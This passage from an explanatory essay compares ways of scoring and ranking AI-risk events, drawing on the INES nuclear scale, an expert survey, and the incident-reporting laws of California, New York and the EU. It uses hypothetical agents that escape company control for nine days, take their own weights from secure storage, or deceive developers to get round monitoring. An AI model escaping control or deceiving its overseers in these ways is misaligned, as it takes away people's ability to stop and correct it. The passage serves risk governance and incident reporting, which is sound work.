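Nuclear regulators use this rule on a scale with steps of about that size. The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) has seven levels, and its designers wanted each to be roughly ten times as severe as the one below. The IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009), published by the International Atomic Energy Agency, tells raters to consider three areas:

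- the impact on people and the environment
- the impact on radiological barriers and controls at major facilities
- the impact on defence in depth, meaning the layers of safety measures that prevent accidents or limit them.

The event's rating is the highest level it reaches in any area. Chernobyl is at level 7, the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island at level 5, and an event that causes a single death from radiation at level 4.

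Defence in depth is the area closest to the nine-day escape. It mainly covers events in which safety measures failed and nothing else happened. The IAEA explains that most reported events are of this kind, and that a scale based only on actual consequences would put them all at level 0, with no way to distinguish them. Scales of AI harm likewise can't distinguish the escape from other events that caused no harm.

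The manual caps events rated under defence in depth at level 3, because they only make an accident more likely. They can reach level 3 only where a significant accident could have followed if every safety measure had failed. Practices with less potential for harm, such as transporting small medical sources, have a lower cap. An AI scale built the same way could rate the escape at level 3 at most and the copy on the disconnected server lower, so neither could outrank an event that killed someone.

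Raters may raise a defence-in-depth rating by one level for problems such as poor procedures or a weak safety culture. One level represents roughly a tenfold increase in severity, but the cap also prevents this adjustment from giving a near miss the rating of an accident.

Defence in depth gives the escape a score, as the operations director wants, but for the security director's reason, because it measures what might have followed. The barriers area comes closer to the operations director's view. The manual describes two cases. In one, a reactor core melts inside an intact containment, and harm to the public has become more likely. In the other, contamination spreads, but other defences still keep it from the public. The manual's reason for rating the contamination is that it represents "a major failure in the management of radiological controls". That sounds like a reason to count failed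 control even when nobody outside is in much danger, although the manual does not call the failure bad in itself.

The cap is safer in INES than it would be in a risk register, for two reasons. INES rates events that have already happened, whereas a register row has to cover the next escape, which may reach a hospital. Also, no reactor failure takes away a population's say in its future. An AI scale with the same cap would rank a permanent takeover of every government below a single death if the takeover hurt no one.

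Grouping matters in INES as it does in the register. According to Wikipedia's *International Nuclear Event Scale*, the Fukushima accident rose from level 5 to level 7 when raters combined the events at three reactor units into one and used their total release. Until then, the rule had counted only the largest event.

A single level also doesn't show which area produced it. Level 3 may mean that people received radiation or only that safety systems failed. The IAEA partly makes up for this by asking whoever announces a rating to list any confirmed consequences and say clearly if there were none. It also warns against using INES to compare the safety of facilities or countries, or to decide on an emergency response.

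### The highest harm in an expert survey

The 272 experts in the survey by Saeri and colleagues followed a similar rule. For each risk, they spread 100 points over five severity levels, which were defined for ten areas of harm. MIT FutureTech reports that if several types of harm were possible, the experts had to use the highest level. A disaster that killed people and destroyed property therefore did not get a higher severity level for causing both kinds of harm.

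The instruction to take the highest level makes the result depend heavily on how each area defines its levels. Judged on deaths alone, an event that killed 900,000 people would be only "severe", one level below a $150 billion loss that killed nobody. With levels this uneven, the highest one may come from the area where a high level is easiest to reach instead of the area with the worst harm. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may also have concentrated on whatever was easiest to quantify, such as money.

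The rule also can't select a harm that has no area of its own. The survey included harm to AI systems themselves, which none of the ten areas covered. Experts had to adapt the area for human and civil rights, and many found this difficult. Saeri and colleagues left the results out of their main charts and caution against taking the low ratings to mean that experts thought the risk was unimportant. Loss of control has no area either. An expert could put a permanent takeover under "authoritarian lock-in", but no area covers a company that cannot stop its own agent.

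### Legal triggers for reporting an incident

Laws on AI incidents mostly do without scores. They list conditions and require a report if an event meets any of them. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines a "critical safety incident" as any of four things:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or removes them without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results
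- harm results from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

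In California, loss of control therefore counts only if it causes an injury or forms part of a catastrophe. The deception condition is the only one that an event can meet before anyone is harmed, and it requires increased danger. The list could reflect a security director's priorities, but it omits a case that an operations director would look for, an agent that ran for nine days and did no damage.

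California's *Labor Code section 1107*, the whistleblower protection part of the same law, has a slightly wider list, in which tampering with weights or removing them also counts if it damages property.

New York has adopted the same four conditions in its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, whose final wording is in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary. California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, while New York gives them 72 hours, which can start as soon as they know enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Both states require developers to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

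The EU Code's reporting rules apply earlier in the chain of events, covering a model's removal of its own weights from secure storage even if no one is injured. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), developers must also report when they know or reasonably suspect that a model has caused a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers who do not follow the Code may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gave 2 August 2026 as the date the European Commission would begin enforcing the Act's rules for these models.

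Suppose the company trained the research agent's model itself and is subject to all these rules. Whether it must report the escape then depends on what happens in the scenario.

| Version of the escape | California and New York | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| No deception and no damage | No | Yes, if the agent took its weights out of secure storage |
| The agent hid its plan, and the risk of catastrophe clearly rose | Yes | Yes, on the same condition |
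| No deception; hospitals lose power but nobody is hurt | No, unless property damage exceeds $1 billion | Yes, if the disruption is serious |
| No deception; one patient dies because of the escape | Yes | Yes |

### Why "or" cannot inflate a total

If the escape cut off power to hospitals and 60 patients died, it could meet three of California's conditions, those on weights, catastrophic harm and loss of control. All three would rest on the same 60 deaths. The developer would still have only one critical safety incident to report, because an event counts once however many conditions it meets. A company would bring back double counting if it gave the event a point for each condition and ranked it by the total.

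The disadvantage is that the list doesn't rank incidents by severity. An escape that injures one patient and an escape that kills 60 are both critical safety incidents. The EU Code's reporting deadlines, which range from 2 to 15 days, can't supply a ranking either, although the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes them as depending on the severity of the incident. The Code allows less time to report a harmless escape than a fatal accident, so ranking incidents by deadline would treat the escape as more severe.

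When a committee sets both thresholds at the same number, the "or" rule is the highest-score rule with a cut-off, so it also ignores the lower score. With a threshold of 85 units for each part, the research agent's scores of 10 and 80 both fall short, although they add up to 90. If both scores are just below the threshold, the rule misses an event whose total is almost twice the threshold.

Contamination can still cause false alarms. Suppose the company's rule is to report any event with a control score of at least 40. The research agent's clean score of 10 would not lead to a report, but its half-contaminated score of 50 would. A condition about facts, such as "nobody could shut the agent down for 24 hours", avoids this because fear for the hospitals does not change how long the agent ran. California's deception condition is more vulnerable to contamination because someone has to judge whether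 catastrophic risk has materially increased, and a person who sees every deceptive model as a potential catastrophe will nearly always say yes.

### Two columns without a total

A register could also report the state of control in one column and the expected damage in another, without combining them. For the research agent, the control column would read "company could not stop one agent for nine days" and the damage column would read "80 units".

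The control column should hold a description instead of a score. A rating of 4 may partly reflect the rater's fear for the hospitals, while a duration of nine days doesn't depend on who records it. The entry can reuse the line on who lost control from the rewritten register row and add whether they have a clear path to regaining it. Readers may still imagine a disaster when they see the words "could not stop", so the damage figure should appear beside them.

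MIT's *AI Priority Risk View* charts the expert survey's results in a loosely similar way, with severity on one axis and the likelihood of significant harm on the other. But it doesn't show how to separate control from damage, because both axes rest on the experts' assessments of the same harms, so a risk that scores high on one will tend to score high on the other.

Some comparisons are easy with two columns. If two risks are equally likely, and one involves a worse loss of control and at least as much expected damage, that one should rank higher. The comparison is hard when one risk involves a worse loss of control and the other has more expected damage. In the cyberattack, the company keeps control of its agents and the expected damage is 120 units. In the escape, it loses control of one agent and the expected damage is 80 units.

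Somebody then has to decide how much extra damage is worth accepting to avoid losing control. Assessors should not do this by adjusting their entries, because nobody else could see the adjustment. In a company, whoever answers for both the budget and the harm should decide, normally the board or an executive acting for it. But a company has no standing to decide how much damage humanity should accept to keep control over its own future. The people who would lose that control should decide this through their legislatures.

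The board still has to make the trade-off when the total is left out. If it deals with the escape before the cyberattack, and prevention costs the same for each, it has treated nine days without control as equivalent to at least 40 units of damage, or €400,000. That is four times the operations director's answer to the paired question. If the board then puts an equally likely fire with 100 units of damage ahead of the same escape, it has treated those nine days as equivalent to no more than 20 units. These decisions contradict each other, and the board could notice this if it kept a written record of them.

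### A priority rule for ties

The board could simplify its task by ranking risks on damage and using the control column only to break ties. Exact ties are rare, so it would have to decide what counts as close enough. Treating any difference below 10 units as a tie leads to trouble:

| Equally likely risk | Loss of control | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nine days | 80 |
| B | One day | 88 |
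| C | None | 96 |

A and B tie on damage, so A ranks above B because its control loss is worse. B ranks above C for the same reason. But C is 16 units worse than A on damage, which is too large a difference to count as a tie, so C ranks above A. The board's ranking is therefore circular, with A above B, B above C and C above A.

Fixed bands prevent such circles. If the register sorts damage into bands of 0 to 49, 50 to 99 and 100 to 149, then A, B and C share a band and rank in that order. However, the width of the bands then determines how much loss of control counts. A control loss with 51 units of damage outranks an ordinary accident with 99, as though loss of control were worth at least 48 units. If the control loss had caused 99 units of damage, it would rank below an accident with 100, as though loss of control were worth no more than 1. Narrow bands keep the first kind of error small,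 but loss of control then affects the ranking in fewer cases.

Giving control absolute priority is much harder to defend when the loss of control involves a single agent. The disconnected copy, with no expected damage, would outrank an accident that cost the company €10 million. The rule makes more sense for a permanent loss of self-government, which some people would refuse to trade for any amount of money. A board could limit absolute priority to cases in which the public loses control and has no clear way to regain it.

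### Matching the rule to the decision

The table applies all three approaches to five invented events. The events are equally likely, each escape lasts nine days, and the control scores are half-contaminated. The company's reporting rule covers any event in which nobody can shut down an agent for 24 hours or in which the expected damage is at least 50 units.

| Event | Correct total | Highest score | Report? | Control column | Damage column |
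|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack by outside criminals | 120 | 120 | Yes | Kept | 120 |
| Research agent escapes | 90 | 80 | Yes | Lost for nine days | 80 |
| Meeting agent escapes | 18 | 14 | Yes | Lost for nine days | 8 |
| Ordinary accident | 15 | 15 | No | Kept | 15 |
| Copy on the disconnected server | 10 | 10 | Yes | Lost for nine days | 0 |

Taking the highest score ranks these cases better than plain addition does. Addition put the research agent's escape at 130, above the cyberattack. Taking the highest score corrects that order and makes a much smaller mistake, placing the ordinary accident just above the meeting agent's escape. This method is a reasonable stopgap for a register full of old scores. A committee that has a guarded figure for v should add it to c instead, because taking the highest score would discard one of two good numbers.

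Thresholds suit incident reporting. An engineer on duty can tell whether an agent has been out of control for 24 hours, but cannot estimate c. The reporting rule covers the disconnected copy and not the ordinary accident, although the accident is worse. That is acceptable if the aim is to learn how agents escape before one of them does damage. The IAEA uses a threshold for a similar purpose, encouraging countries to share news of an event, within 24 hours if possible, if it reaches level 2 or attracts international public interest.

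A report can then include the details that a threshold leaves out. California's form must include the reasons an event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and reports under the EU Code must describe the harm caused and the chain of events. Regulators can use those details to distinguish a dangerous failure of control from damage that has already happened.

For deployment decisions, two columns with a limit on each are the most informative. Suppose the board will not release an agent that staff cannot shut down within an hour, or one whose escapes would add more than 5 units of expected damage a year. The research agent has a consequence part of 80 and a 10% chance of escaping each year, so it adds 8 units a year and fails on damage as well as control. The engineers then restrict its network access, which cuts the consequence part to 20 and the yearly figure to 2, so the agent now passes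 on damage.

A single total would have fallen from 9 units a year to 3, and a board with one limit of 5 would have approved the release. The control column still shows that the agent could run for nine days before anyone stopped it. Restricting the network did not shorten that time, so the engineers also have to build a shutdown that works from outside the machine running the agent.
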